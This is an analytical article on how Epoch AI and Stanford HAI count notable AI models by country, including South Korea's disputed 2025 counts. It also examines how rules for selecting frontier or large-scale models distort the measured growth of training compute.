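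### Which country gets the credit

Organisations based in the United States developed 43 of the 81 models, those in China developed 19, and those in the UK developed 6. Another 10 each came from a single other country, and 3 came from collaborations across borders.

London-based DeepMind built all six of the British models. Epoch AI classed DeepMind as British until Google merged it with Google Brain in April 2023, and classed models from Google DeepMind as multinational after that. On a chart of models per year, British output would therefore fall to zero after the merger, even if the same people in London kept training models.

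People who use the data don't always follow this rule. In its announcement *LG's EXAONE 3.5 listed in "Notable AI Models"*, LG AI Research counted four recent models from the United States, including Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2, which LG noted was multinational.

Stanford HAI instead credits a model to every country where at least one author of the model's paper works, so a joint model can count several times. Suppose American laboratories release five models alone, Chinese laboratories release two, and American and British researchers build three together. The next table shows how the ten models would count under each rule, and under a third method that splits the credit equally.

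| Rule | United States | China | UK | Multinational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to every country (Stanford HAI) | 8 | 2 | 3 | – | 13 |
| Separate group for joint models (Epoch AI, 2024) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Equal split | 6.5 | 2 | 1.5 | – | 10 |

Stanford HAI's rule requires a paper with named authors, but many commercial models have no such paper. The published figures also seem to fit the rule poorly. Stanford HAI credits Google with 14 notable models in 2025 and the UK with only one from any developer, although a single author in Google DeepMind's London office would be enough to credit a model to the UK. In practice, Stanford HAI may rely mostly on the country Epoch AI has recorded.

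### Two versions of the 2025 counts

The widely quoted counts of 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025 are out of date. They come from *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter in the first edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index, released on 13 April 2026. Stanford HAI later revised them in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), using newer data from Epoch AI.

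| | First edition | Revised edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of Epoch AI's data | 12 February | 22 April | |
| United States | 50 | 59 | +9 |
| China | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| Singapore | not listed | 1 | +1 |
| Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK | 1 each | 1 each | 0 |
| Sum of these counts | 89 | 107 | +18 |
| All notable models from 2025 | 95 | 102 | +7 |

The country counts rose by 18 in total, but the number of models rose by only 7. New models could explain the whole increase only if they averaged more than two countries each, which is unlikely, so Stanford HAI probably also credited countries for models that were already in its total. In the first edition, at least 6 of the 95 models had no country on the chart, perhaps because Epoch AI's staff hadn't entered one yet. Stanford HAI's footnote about the data gives the new date but doesn't explain the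 difference.

The revision also undermines one of the report's findings. Stanford HAI writes in both editions that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, when it counted 98. Its original count for 2025 was 95, which supported the claim, but the revised count is 102.

Even the original comparison was between a year that Epoch AI had only just started to fill in and one it had been adding to for more than a year. Stanford HAI's first counts for 2024 included 40 models from the United States, 15 from China, 3 from France and one each from South Korea, Canada, Israel and Saudi Arabia, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Exaone 3.5, Stanford 'AI Index Report' Korea's Only AI Model*. The total rose from 62 in these first counts to 89 in the first counts for 2025, an increase of about 44%. Some of that increase may be due to better searching, but there is no good evidence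 of a fall.

### What South Korea said was missing

South Korea first complained about the AI Index in 2024. That year's edition counted foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many uses. It listed 109 from the United States, 20 from China, 8 from the UK, 4 from the United Arab Emirates and none from South Korea, according to 장 (2026) in the ZDNet Korea report *"韓 모델 또 누락"…'AI 3강' 노린 정부, 스탠포드 지표 정조준*. The Ministry of Science and ICT protested through South Korea's consulate in San Francisco, pointing to existing models from Naver, LG, Samsung, Konan Technology and NCSoft.

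The following year's edition included one notable Korean model, LG's EXAONE 3.5. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline* described this as a partial redemption after the previous edition's "humiliating" count of zero.

On 14 April 2026, DigitalToday quoted the ministry as welcoming third place in the new report, with five models, up from fourth a year earlier. Nine days later the ministry announced that Stanford HAI had left some models out and would raise the number to eight. The ministry had asked Stanford HAI to check again, and so had ZDNet Korea, according to 장.

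The original five models were all from LG and Naver. The three additions were Upstage's Solar Open 100B, SK Telecom's A.X K1 and a model from NC AI. All three came from a government project to develop Korean foundation models. The project held its first public presentation on 30 December 2025.

The simplest explanation is that Epoch AI hadn't yet added the three models when Stanford HAI took its first snapshot, only six weeks after that presentation. But Bizhankook quotes a vice minister as saying that all five teams in the project already had models on Epoch AI's notable list. The article is about plans to recruit another team, which joined in February, so the models were probably on the list by the time of the snapshot. In that case, Stanford HAI may have missed them because the country field was blank, or because Epoch AI had recorded a release date in 2026. A blank country field would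 also help explain why the country counts rose so much more than the total.

Translation makes such models harder to track. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* calls NC AI's model Baeki, a transliteration of its Korean name. DigitalToday has the same list of eight but calls the model VARCO, the name of the NCSoft model that the ministry had cited in 2024. A Taiwanese report, 吳 (2026), *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型*, calls LG's K-EXAONE "K-Xavier". Anyone filling in a database from translated news could easily enter one model twice or mistake a new model for an old one.

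Some publications kept using the old numbers after the correction. *한국 AI 산업의 위상과 도약 과제* (권, 2026), a Korean research institute's analysis of the AI Index, still gave South Korea five models on 29 May, five weeks after the ministry's announcement. 吳 used the revised figures of 59, 35 and 8 in early June, but EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* (2026) still used 50, 30 and 5 on 19 November.

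Partly to prevent another mistake, the ministry and the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, opened an AI policy centre on 30 June 2026. One of its jobs is to keep records of Korean models and industry data and supply them to foreign organisations that compare countries. 장 reports that some people in the industry welcomed this because Korean companies differ in whether they write technical reports or papers, how many benchmark results they release and whether they let outsiders use their models. A foreign researcher would find it hard to compile a complete list from public sources.

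### Eight notable models and 1,845 uploads

Accounts based in South Korea published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, according to *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026). That is about 230 times the number of notable Korean models from all of 2025.

The figure comes from the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea, which also looked at which models the developers had built on. Chinese models were the basis for 49.3% of the uploads, American models for 35.9% and Korean models for 14.9%. Alibaba's Qwen was the basis for 864 uploads. In 2023, only 1.2% of new Korean models had a Chinese base.

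One person can fine-tune an existing model and upload several versions, each of which counts toward the 1,845 uploads. The total therefore measures how many models Korean developers adapt and share, but it is weak evidence of whether they can train a large model from scratch.

The notable list has the opposite problem, because it includes so few models and doesn't measure how much developers use them. LG's EXAONE was the basis for 9.3% of the uploads, or about 170 models, and Kakao's Kanana for about 50. But no Kanana model is among the eight on Stanford HAI's list.

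A count of notable models also does not measure how good they are. By August 2026, all four teams then in the government project had a new model on Epoch AI's list, and each model added one to South Korea's count. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scored the four models 47, 37, 35 and 31 on its general index, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*. The government had commissioned these tests for its evaluation of the teams, in which they made up 25 of 100 points. Edaily reports that the government then dropped Motif, the company with the highest score on the index, after giving it lower marks than its rivals for usability and applicability.

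Sha Sajadieh, who leads the AI Index at Stanford HAI, said in an interview that the index alone can't settle how competitive South Korea is, because it doesn't rank countries overall. *스탠퍼드 AI인덱스 총괄 "한국, AI 3강 가려면 특화모델 더 내놔야"* (김, 2026) reports Sajadieh's view that the country is strong in patents per person, chips and robotics, but that its Korean-language models haven't reached the top of the global benchmarks in the index. South Korea's third place may still be right, since *AAII* (Kim, 2026) reports that an assessment based on Artificial Analysis's index also put the country in a "solid third place".

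### When a place on the list becomes a national goal

South Korea's government aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, according to the national AI plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). The government expects to spend 530 billion won on the foundation model project by 2027, according to 吳, and officials use Epoch AI's list as evidence that the spending is effective. The vice minister quoted by Bizhankook called the listing of all five teams a success. Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the list as a leading measure of how competitive countries and companies are in AI.

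This attention can improve the database, because the ministry's staff read Korean, know the companies and can find documents that a web search would miss. Adding a model that meets Epoch AI's criteria makes the database more accurate, whoever suggested it.

The trouble is that other countries may not get the same help. The number of models recorded for a country depends on how many qualify and how many of those staff find:

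recorded models = qualifying models × share found

Suppose two countries each have 10 qualifying models, and Epoch AI finds and lists five from each. If one government then sends in enough information to get eight of its country's models listed, all eight qualify, but the country now appears to be 60% ahead of the other and its output appears to have grown by 60%, even though both countries still have 10 qualifying models.

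South Korea's count rose by 60% in Stanford HAI's revision, while the counts for the United States and China rose by 18% and 17%. This is only weak evidence that lobbying changed the comparison, because South Korea gained just three models, going from five to eight. The United States gained nine, and South Korea ranked third both before and after the revision.

On 11 August 2026, *독파모 4개 팀 모두 해냈다…美 에포크AI '주목할 모델' 선정* (김, 2026) reported that only the United States, China and South Korea had produced notable models so far that year. The UK, France, Canada and Singapore each had one in 2025. At that rate, the expected total for the four countries by 11 August would be about 2.4, and the chance of none would be about 9%. Their absence could be due to chance, but Epoch AI may also have been slower to add models from countries whose governments weren't sending it information.

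There is much less evidence about undercounting elsewhere. Neither Japan nor India is on Stanford HAI's chart for 2025, although the 2024 search covered Japanese, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are also missing, despite having had models in earlier editions. Developers in the Gulf can train large models, since Falcon-180B came from Abu Dhabi. But the chart covers only selected places, so a missing country doesn't necessarily have a count of zero. To find out whether these countries are undercounted, someone would have to check their models one by one, as South Korea did with its own.

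China is probably better covered than it was in 2022. When Stanford HAI revised its counts, the Chinese count rose by almost the same percentage as the American one, which suggests that Chinese models weren't being added much later than American ones. Openness may help, because staff can find downloadable models on Hugging Face without reading Chinese. On the 2024 list, 12 of the 19 Chinese models (63%) were available to download, compared with 26 of the other 62 (42%). Closed Chinese models could still be missing in larger numbers.

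A few extra models from one country hardly change measured growth rates. If three models with a tenth of the average compute joined a list of 95 for one year, that year's geometric mean compute would fall by about 7%. A new search in many languages could have a much larger effect. If it added 20 such models to a recent year that had 60, the mean would fall by a factor of 1.8, and an analyst would underestimate recent growth unless the search had covered earlier years just as well.

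Epoch AI could make the effect of lobbying easier to measure by recording how it found each model, including whether a government or the developer had suggested it. Analysts could then compare countries with and without those suggestions. They can already look up which notability tests each of the eight Korean models passed. Given what Sajadieh said, most of them seem unlikely to have achieved state-of-the-art performance on a global benchmark, but some may have qualified through training cost or by leading a Korean-language benchmark. If a model passed none of the recorded tests, staff may have used their discretion to include it, and it would be unclear whether they would have done the same for a model that no ministry had mentioned.

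## The rules that pick out frontier and large-scale models

A notable model can take little compute to train, so a growth rate for all notable models mixes the largest training runs with much smaller ones. To measure how fast the largest runs are growing, analysts have to separate them first, and they have used at least five rules to do it. Each rule compares a model's training compute with a cut-off. The rules differ mainly in what makes the cut-off change, if anything does.

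### Five rules

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, which includes every model with more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute. A model's status depends only on its own compute estimate. Epoch AI notes that some regulatory frameworks use this threshold. A fixed number suits regulators because a company can check its own model without knowing what its competitors have trained.

Under the second rule, a running top N, an analyst keeps a model if fewer than N models released earlier used more compute. A model stays on the list after larger ones overtake it, so the list grows well past N entries. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, started with 276 notable models from October 2015 to the end of 2023 and found 41 that had been in the top 10 at release. They left out fine-tuned versions of models already on the list.

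The third rule keeps only record-setters, meaning models that used more compute than every earlier one. This is a running top N with N equal to 1. Sevilla and colleagues used record-setters to check their main results but cautioned against fitting trends to them because a few outliers can dominate the fit.

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) used a looser version of the record rule, keeping any model that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. Epoch AI later described these models as "within 10%" of the record holder's compute, which sounds like at least 90%, but Lohn's wording makes clear that the cut-off is one-tenth of the record.

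The fifth rule, which Sevilla and colleagues used in 2022, compares a model with others from about the same time:

z = (log10 of the model's compute − average log10 for nearby models) / standard deviation for nearby models

The standard deviation measures how widely the nearby models spread around their average. A model counted as large-scale if z was at least 0.76. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), this threshold keeps the top 22%. In practice it kept 20 of the 83 systems from 2016 to 2022, or 24%.

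Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then set a threshold to reproduce that selection. They named 13 systems, including OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, that could reasonably be classified either way. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 would have raised the number of large-scale systems from 20 to 32. They give the window for nearby models as 1.5 years in one place and 2 years in another, so it is unclear which they used.

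In 2024, Epoch AI replaced this rule with a running top 10. It considered the new rule simpler, less sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute, and closer to what people intuitively mean by a frontier model.

### Top 5 or top 10

Epoch AI uses a top 5 cutoff for the database's frontier column but a top 10 cutoff in the overview of its documentation. The main database page now uses the top 10 too, although an earlier version used the top 5. In a changelog entry for 2 May 2025, Epoch AI wrote that it had "clarified" the criterion for the frontier column, but it did not state the old or new criterion.

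The chart of frontier language models in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026) also uses a top-5 rule. It follows the five largest language models, so a model could be on it without being among the five largest AI models of all kinds.

An analyst who needs a particular N can avoid the problem by ignoring the frontier column and ranking the models from their dates and compute figures. The ranking should use the whole database, including models from before the period under study. If the analyst first discards the models from before 2018, for example, the first 10 models of 2018 will all be in the top 10, however small they are.

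### Twelve invented models

The following table applies all five rules to twelve invented models, released four months apart. It uses a top 2 because a top 10 would include nearly all of them. The z column uses a window of 1.5 years on either side and includes the model itself in the average. Model A counts as a record because nothing came before it.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 10^23 | Top 2 at release | z of 0.76 or more | Record | At least 10% of record |
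|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Jan 2020 | 1 × 10^21 | | yes | | yes | yes |
| B | May 2020 | 1 × 10^22 | | yes | | yes | yes |
| C | Sep 2020 | 1 × 10^20 | | | | | |
| D | Jan 2021 | 1 × 10^24 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| E | May 2021 | 3 × 10^22 | | yes | | | |
| F | Sep 2021 | 3 × 10^21 | | | | | |
| G | Jan 2022 | 2 × 10^23 | yes | yes | | | yes |
| H | May 2022 | 5 × 10^22 | | | | | |
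| I | Sep 2022 | 6 × 10^23 | yes | yes | yes | | yes |
| J | Jan 2023 | 2 × 10^24 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| K | May 2023 | 3 × 10^23 | yes | | | | yes |
| L | Sep 2023 | 1.2 × 10^23 | yes | | | | |

Only D and J qualify under every rule. Model E was in the top 2 at release but used 3% as much compute as D, the record holder. Model K used 15% of the record compute but ranked fourth. Model L counts as large-scale because it meets the fixed floor, even though five earlier models were larger.

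Small details of a rule can change which models it selects. Model I has a z of 0.87 with the 1.5-year window but would narrowly miss the threshold with a 2-year window, at 0.75. Its z would have been 1.32 on the day of its release, before larger models came out and raised the average. Under the other four rules, a model's status at release is final unless someone corrects an estimate or adds an earlier model to the database. If Lohn's rule had required 90% of the record instead of 10%, it would have kept four of these models instead of seven.

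Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of compute in each subset gives very different growth rates:

| Rule | Models kept | Fitted growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5.1x |
| Over 10^23 FLOP | 6 | 0.67x |
| Top 2 at release | 7 | 7.5x |
| z of 0.76 or more | 3 | 1.1x |
| Record-setters | 4 | 9.6x |
| At least 10% of the record | 7 | 4.9x |

Three or four models are too few to fit a trend to, and much of the variation here is due to chance and to Model D. D represents AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. An outlier like this can keep later models from setting records for years. Without D in the table, E, G and I would all be record-setters. Similarly, when Sevilla and colleagues removed the two AlphaGo systems from the 2022 dataset, the number of record-setters between 2016 and 2022 rose from seven to nine.

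The low figure for the fixed floor is partly bad luck too, but a fixed floor also pulls measured growth down in large samples.

### How a fixed floor hides growth

Suppose the logarithm of training compute follows a normal distribution each year. Its average rises by g orders of magnitude a year, and its standard deviation, s, stays the same. An analyst keeps only the models above a fixed floor. Let a be the distance from the average up to the floor, in units of s:

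a = (log10 of the floor − average log10 of compute) / s

For a normal distribution, the models above the floor have an average of

average above the floor = average of all models + s × L

where L is the height of the standard normal curve at a, divided by the share of models above the floor. After a year of growth, the average of all models has risen by g, so a has fallen by g/s. L falls as well, by about L(L − a) for each unit that a falls. Subtracting this from the growth gives

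measured growth = g × (1 − d), where d = L(L − a)

d is always between 0 and 1, so measured growth is positive but slower than true growth. If a is 1, the curve's height is 0.242 and the share above the floor is 0.159. L is therefore 1.525, and d is 1.525 × 0.525, or 0.80. Measured growth in orders of magnitude is then a fifth of true growth, so true growth of 4x per year is measured as 4^0.2, or 1.3x.

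| Floor's position (a) | Share of models above it | d | Measured growth when true growth is 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.89 | 1.2x |
| 1 | 16% | 0.80 | 1.3x |
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 1.7x |
| −1 | 84% | 0.37 | 2.4x |
| −2 | 98% | 0.11 | 3.4x |

As training compute grows, more ordinary models cross the minimum compute threshold each year. They join the list near the bottom and hold down its average, even while the compute used to train the top models keeps growing at the full rate.

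This can also make steady growth look like an acceleration. If s is 1.5 orders of magnitude and compute grows 4x per year, a falls by 0.4 a year and takes about five years to go from 1 to −1. In that time, the measured growth rate rises from 1.3x to 2.4x per year. The average compute of models above the floor grows 1.7x per year over the period, while the average for all models grows at a steady 4x.

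The number of models above the floor also rises even if developers release the same number of models every year. With 100 releases a year, it goes from 16 to 84 over those five years. Rahman and colleagues counted 21 large-scale models from 2022 and 42 from 2023. More companies were certainly training large models by then, but some of the increase would have happened anyway because the typical model was getting larger.

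A fixed floor therefore becomes less useful for finding the leading models. Grok 4's training compute is already about 5,000 times the 10^23 FLOP floor. Rahman and colleagues calculated that, at 4x growth, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be over 1,000 times smaller than the largest models by 2026. They suggested monitoring thresholds may have to rise if regulators want to focus on the leading models.

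The calculation depends on the shape of the distribution. If the number of models falls by the same factor with each order of magnitude above the floor, for instance, the average above the floor doesn't rise, and true growth shows up only as a larger number of models. Whatever the shape, fitting a growth rate to the averages of a large-scale list is risky.

The large-scale list is still suitable for studying the very largest models. Once the database has at least ten models above 10^23 FLOP, any later model in the running top 10 must also exceed that threshold. From then on, applying the top-10 rule to the large-scale list gives the same models as applying it to the full database.

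### Floors that rise

The same calculation works for a floor that moves. If it rises by f orders of magnitude a year, then

measured growth = (1 − d) × g + d × f

Measured growth is a weighted average of the models' own growth and the growth of the inclusion floor, which is zero if the floor is fixed. When the floor is high enough to exclude most models, measured growth depends mainly on how fast the floor rises.

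Epoch AI's cost test for notable models has a floor of this kind, set at 1% of the record cost, so the floor grows as fast as the record. Suppose typical training costs double every year, the record grows 4x per year, and the floor is one standard deviation above the average. The training costs of the models that pass will appear to grow by about 3.5x per year, much closer to the record's 4x than to the typical 2x. If the floor were instead fixed at $1 million, also one standard deviation above the average, they would appear to grow by only about 1.1x per year. The 1% floor doesn't distort measured growth if typical costs and the record grow at the same rate.

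The rising floor probably affects trends in the notable subset much less than the example suggests, because a cheaper model can still qualify through another test.

A threshold set in dollars also rises over time when measured in compute. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that pace, the compute that $1 million buys doubles about every 1.7 years.

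Lohn's rule also sets the cut-off relative to the record, at 10% instead of 1%. The 2022 rule sets it relative to nearby models, so under the assumptions here, f equals g and the measured rate is correct. This holds only if the database covers ordinary models equally well in every period, because they determine the average and standard deviation.

### The largest of a growing sample

Looking only at the largest models can cause the opposite error. The more models there are, the further the largest one tends to be above the average. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the exact values for a normal distribution, where the largest of 10 random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the largest of 100 is 2.51.

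Suppose a database has 10 models from one year and 100 from a year a decade later. Compute grows 4x per year, or 0.60 orders of magnitude, and s is 1.5. The extra models raise the largest by another

(2.51 − 1.54) × 1.5 = 1.45 orders of magnitude

over the ten years, or 0.145 a year. The largest model of the year therefore grows by 10^(0.60 + 0.145), or about 5.6x per year. In a running top 10, a model also has to compete with those from earlier years, but the result is similar. If the number of entries had been growing at the same pace beforehand, the measured rate would be a little under 6x.

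The effect is stronger for the average of several top models than for the single largest. A University of Washington table gives the expected value at each rank for samples of up to 39. The next table, calculated from those values, shows the effect if the number of models rises from 10 to 30 over ten years, with the same growth and spread.

| Models averaged each year | Standard deviations above the mean, out of 10 models | Out of 30 models | Measured growth when true growth is 4x |
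|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 1.54 | 2.04 | 4.8x |
| Top 3 | 1.07 | 1.67 | 4.9x |
| Top 5 | 0.74 | 1.45 | 5.1x |

In a sample of 10 models, the top 5 make up half and include some fairly ordinary ones, while in a sample of 30 they make up only a sixth.

Training compute can appear to grow among record-setting models even if its distribution across all models stays the same. If developers release 10 models a year and the logarithm of compute always follows the same normal distribution, the largest model so far is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean after one year and 2.51 after ten. With a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the record grows 28-fold over those nine years, or about 1.45x per year. More generally, a maximum can show a trend without any change in the average, as explained on a San José State University page about sample maximums.

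Whether this is an error depends on why the sample grew. If more companies are training models, the largest training run really does grow by 5.6x per year, but that figure doesn't measure how fast a typical developer's compute is growing. If the number of entries grew only because staff searched more thoroughly, the extra growth isn't real for the largest run or for a typical developer.

The second case has little effect on the measured growth of the largest model, because a thorough search mostly adds small models. Suppose the database again goes from 10 models to 100, but the 90 additions come from a group whose average is two standard deviations lower. The largest of those 90 would be, on average, only 0.47 standard deviations above the main group's mean, compared with 1.54 for the largest of the original 10. It would rarely be the largest overall, so the measured growth of the largest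 model would stay at about 4.0x. Average compute for all 100 models would appear to grow by only 2.1x per year, because the new entries would lower the average by 2.7 orders of magnitude over the decade.

### Why Cottier and colleagues chose the top 10

Cottier and colleagues preferred a running top 10 mainly because it depends very little on how many smaller models the database includes. Rules based on percentiles or on distance from a trend use every model in the database to set the cut-off. A running top 10 only requires the database to include the largest models.

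Suppose staff find five more models from June 2022, each trained with 10^21 FLOP, and add them to the twelve invented models. None of the five qualifies under any rule, but they lower the average for that period. This raises the z of G and K above 0.76, so the number of large-scale models under the 2022 rule rises from three to five. The other four lists stay the same.

Cottier and colleagues compared the top-10 rule with three other selection methods and found broadly similar cost trends with most of them. The exception was selecting the models furthest above the long-run compute trend, which excluded many earlier models and made costs appear to grow more slowly. They attributed this to an "artificially flat floor". A cut-off at a set distance above the trend line rises only as fast as the line. If the leading models start close to the line and then pull away from it, many early ones fall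 below the cut-off while later ones pass easily. The early models that do pass are unusually large, so the fitted cost trend starts too high and rises too slowly.

The choice of 10 was a compromise between having enough models to fit a trend and staying close to the frontier. Among the twelve invented models, a top-1 rule keeps four, a top-2 rule keeps seven and a top-3 rule keeps nine. The top-3 rule includes C, the smallest model in the table, because only two models came before it. The choice seems to matter little in real data with a long history. Cottier and colleagues found similar growth in costs with an N of 3, 5 or 20, and Epoch AI found similar growth in compute with every N from 5 to 20.

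The main weakness of the top 10 is that developers often publish least about the leading models. If a leading model has no compute figure, a smaller one takes its place. Suppose developers release 30 models in a year, again with an s of 1.5, and the two largest have no published compute. The apparent top 5 are then the models ranked third to seventh. According to the University of Washington values, their average is 1.05 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.45, which makes compute look about 3.9 times lower. If companies stop publishing partway through the period, the fitted line loses about a year of growth at the usual rate of 4x per year.

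## How much the measured growth rate changes with the selection

In 2024, Epoch AI ran the clearest published test of selection by applying three rules to the same database. It fitted growth rates to models released from 2010 to May 2024, both for all notable models and for the top 10 at release. It also reapplied the 2022 rule, which selects models by how much their compute exceeds that of others from about the same time.

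| Rule | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 distance rule | 3.7x | 3.4x to 4.0x | 6.4 months | about 690x |
| All notable models | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x | 5.9 months | about 1,160x |
| Top 10 at release | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x | 5.0 months | about 4,180x |

Researchers designed both the distance rule and the top-10 rule to pick out the largest models of their time. The doubling times differ by less than a month and a half, but after five years the two rates are sixfold apart:

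(5.3 / 3.7)^5 = 6.0

At 4x per year, a factor of six is about 16 months of growth. The two bootstrap intervals don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap.

Epoch AI recommends summarising recent growth as 4x to 5x per year because several ways of measuring it give a figure in or near that range. The 3.7x and 5.3x figures are both outside it.

### The same rules with an earlier end date

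The gap between the growth rates under the selection rules was much wider a few years earlier. For 2010 to June 2020, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2x per year for notable models (90% interval 2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x for frontier models (5.9x to 8.0x). Compounded over five years, the frontier rate gives 47 times as much growth as the notable rate.

Epoch AI started from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that was the largest in mid-2020 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and projected growth of 4x and 5x per year to the release dates of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The next table adds the two rates an analyst could have measured in June 2020, to check which selection rule would have given the better prediction.

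| Growth per year from GPT-3 | Predicted for March 2023 (FLOP) | Predicted for December 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2x (notable models to June 2020) | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 4x | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 5x | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 6.9x (frontier models to June 2020) | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI's estimate for the real model | 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 5 × 10^25 (Gemini Ultra) |

The frontier rule covers the right kind of model for this forecast, but it did worse than the rule for notable models. The frontier rate would have overestimated Gemini Ultra more than fivefold, while the notable-model rate would have underestimated it a little less than threefold. The frontier rate was too high because it included very fast growth from the early 2010s that had already ended. The 4x and 5x rows come much closer, but Epoch AI chose that range in 2024, when it already had estimates for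 both models.

Using only recent data keeps earlier growth out of the estimate but leaves too few models to estimate the rate precisely. From February 2022 to May 2024, notable models grew 4.4x per year, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Epoch AI also fitted a trend for notable models that could change speed once, at whatever date fitted best. The later rate was 5.6x per year, with an interval of 3.9x to over 100,000x. In some of the resamples used to calculate that interval, the later period was probably so short that a handful of models determined its slope.

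### The size of the top group

The number of models counted as the top group hardly changes the measured growth rate. Epoch AI tried the top N models for every N from 5 to 20, and the growth rate for 2010 to May 2024 stayed between 5.15x per year (N = 11) and 5.44x per year (N = 17). The rate did not steadily rise or fall as N increased. After five years of growth, the highest rate gives a total only about 30% larger than the lowest.

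Some of this agreement is automatic, since every model in the top 5 is also in the top 20. The test also covers far fewer models than the full notable list, where the rate falls to 4.1x. Epoch AI has used both a top 5 and a top 10 to define the frontier, but the choice makes little difference for this period, with rates of 5.32x and 5.27x respectively.

In a separate analysis of what drives the growth, Epoch AI found that compute for the top 10 models had grown 4.2x per year since 2018, with 80% of its resamples between 3.7x and 4.6x. Using the top 5 or top 15 instead made no statistically significant difference, and the results were very similar for any starting year from 2017 to 2019.

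That analysis also shows that missing data can matter more than N. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to chip speed (1.41x per year), the number of chips (1.69x) and training time (1.53x). Multiplied together, they give

1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53 = 3.6x per year

But when Epoch AI used only the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x per year. The first calculation, which gave 3.6x, combines three somewhat different sets of models, because some models have a known chip type but no known training time, for example. Both rates describe the top 10, but over five years the difference compounds to a factor of 2.2.

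### Language models and single companies

The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x per year (7.4x to 12.2x) from June 2017 to May 2024, much faster than that of notable models in general. For the top 10 language models since about mid-2020, Epoch AI found growth of only 5.0x per year (3.1x to 7.3x). Compounded over five years, the first rate gives about 25 times as much growth as the second.

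The largest language models appear to grow more slowly than the rest because of the period measured. A single trend line through the top 10 language models from June 2017 onward gives growth of 10.0x per year, about the same as for all notable language models. Both groups started from a low base, because language models were small compared with the largest systems of 2017. According to Epoch AI, developers scaled them up quickly until, with GPT-3, they were among the largest models of any kind, and after that they could grow only as fast as the frontier.

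The fastest rate in the 2024 report is for OpenAI's flagship GPT models, at 10.9x per year. It rests on five models, and its interval runs from 4.0x to 62.6x. Over five years, that is anything from a thousandfold increase to nearly a billionfold. Compute figures from a newer table by Epoch AI show why one line fits these models so badly:

| Step | Increase in compute | Time between releases | Growth per year |
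|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-3 | 17,000x | 2.0 years | 134x |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 68x | 2.8 years | 4.5x |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 10x | 2.0 years | 3.2x |

GPT-1 was a small research model, so most of the 10.9x reflects how little compute OpenAI used in 2018. Epoch AI found that compute grew 5.3x per year (2.5x to 10.2x) in a wider sample of OpenAI's largest models, from August 2017 to May 2024. The rate was 4.9x for Google DeepMind, starting in 2012, and 7.1x for Meta, starting in 2015. The intervals are wide enough that compute may have grown at the same rate at all three companies.

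### The two AlphaGo systems

Growth among the largest models of all kinds slowed around 2018. Epoch AI measured the slowdown by fitting two straight lines that meet at a break date. This fit described the top 10 models better than a single line did in every resample. The growth rate after the break depends heavily on two Go-playing outliers from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

| Fit to the top 10, up to May 2024 | With both AlphaGo systems | Without them |
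|---|---|---|
| One line since 2010 | 5.3x | 5.3x |
| After about 2018, two lines that meet | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| After about 2018, two lines with a jump between them | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) |

The two systems barely change the slope of the single line because they fall near the middle of the period, where unusually high points mainly raise the whole line. In the second row, they fall close to the break and raise the start of the later line, so it rises less steeply to 2024. Just two models in the top-10 list therefore lower the recent growth rate from 4.2x to 3.3x, a difference that compounds to more than threefold over five years.

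Sevilla and colleagues had the same problem in 2022 with record-setting models. For 2016 to 2022, the doubling time was 8.5 months with two AlphaGo systems included and 7.5 months without them. The interval for the first figure was 2.3 to 19.3 months, so there was hardly a usable trend until the two systems were excluded.

There are good arguments for and against leaving them out. Epoch AI excluded them because they were unusual game-playing systems, and most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. This makes them a poor guide to how fast developers were scaling up other models. But removing points that don't fit a trend always makes it look tidier. The argument about simulated games is also weaker now than in 2024, because developers also spend compute generating training data when they use reinforcement learning on language models.

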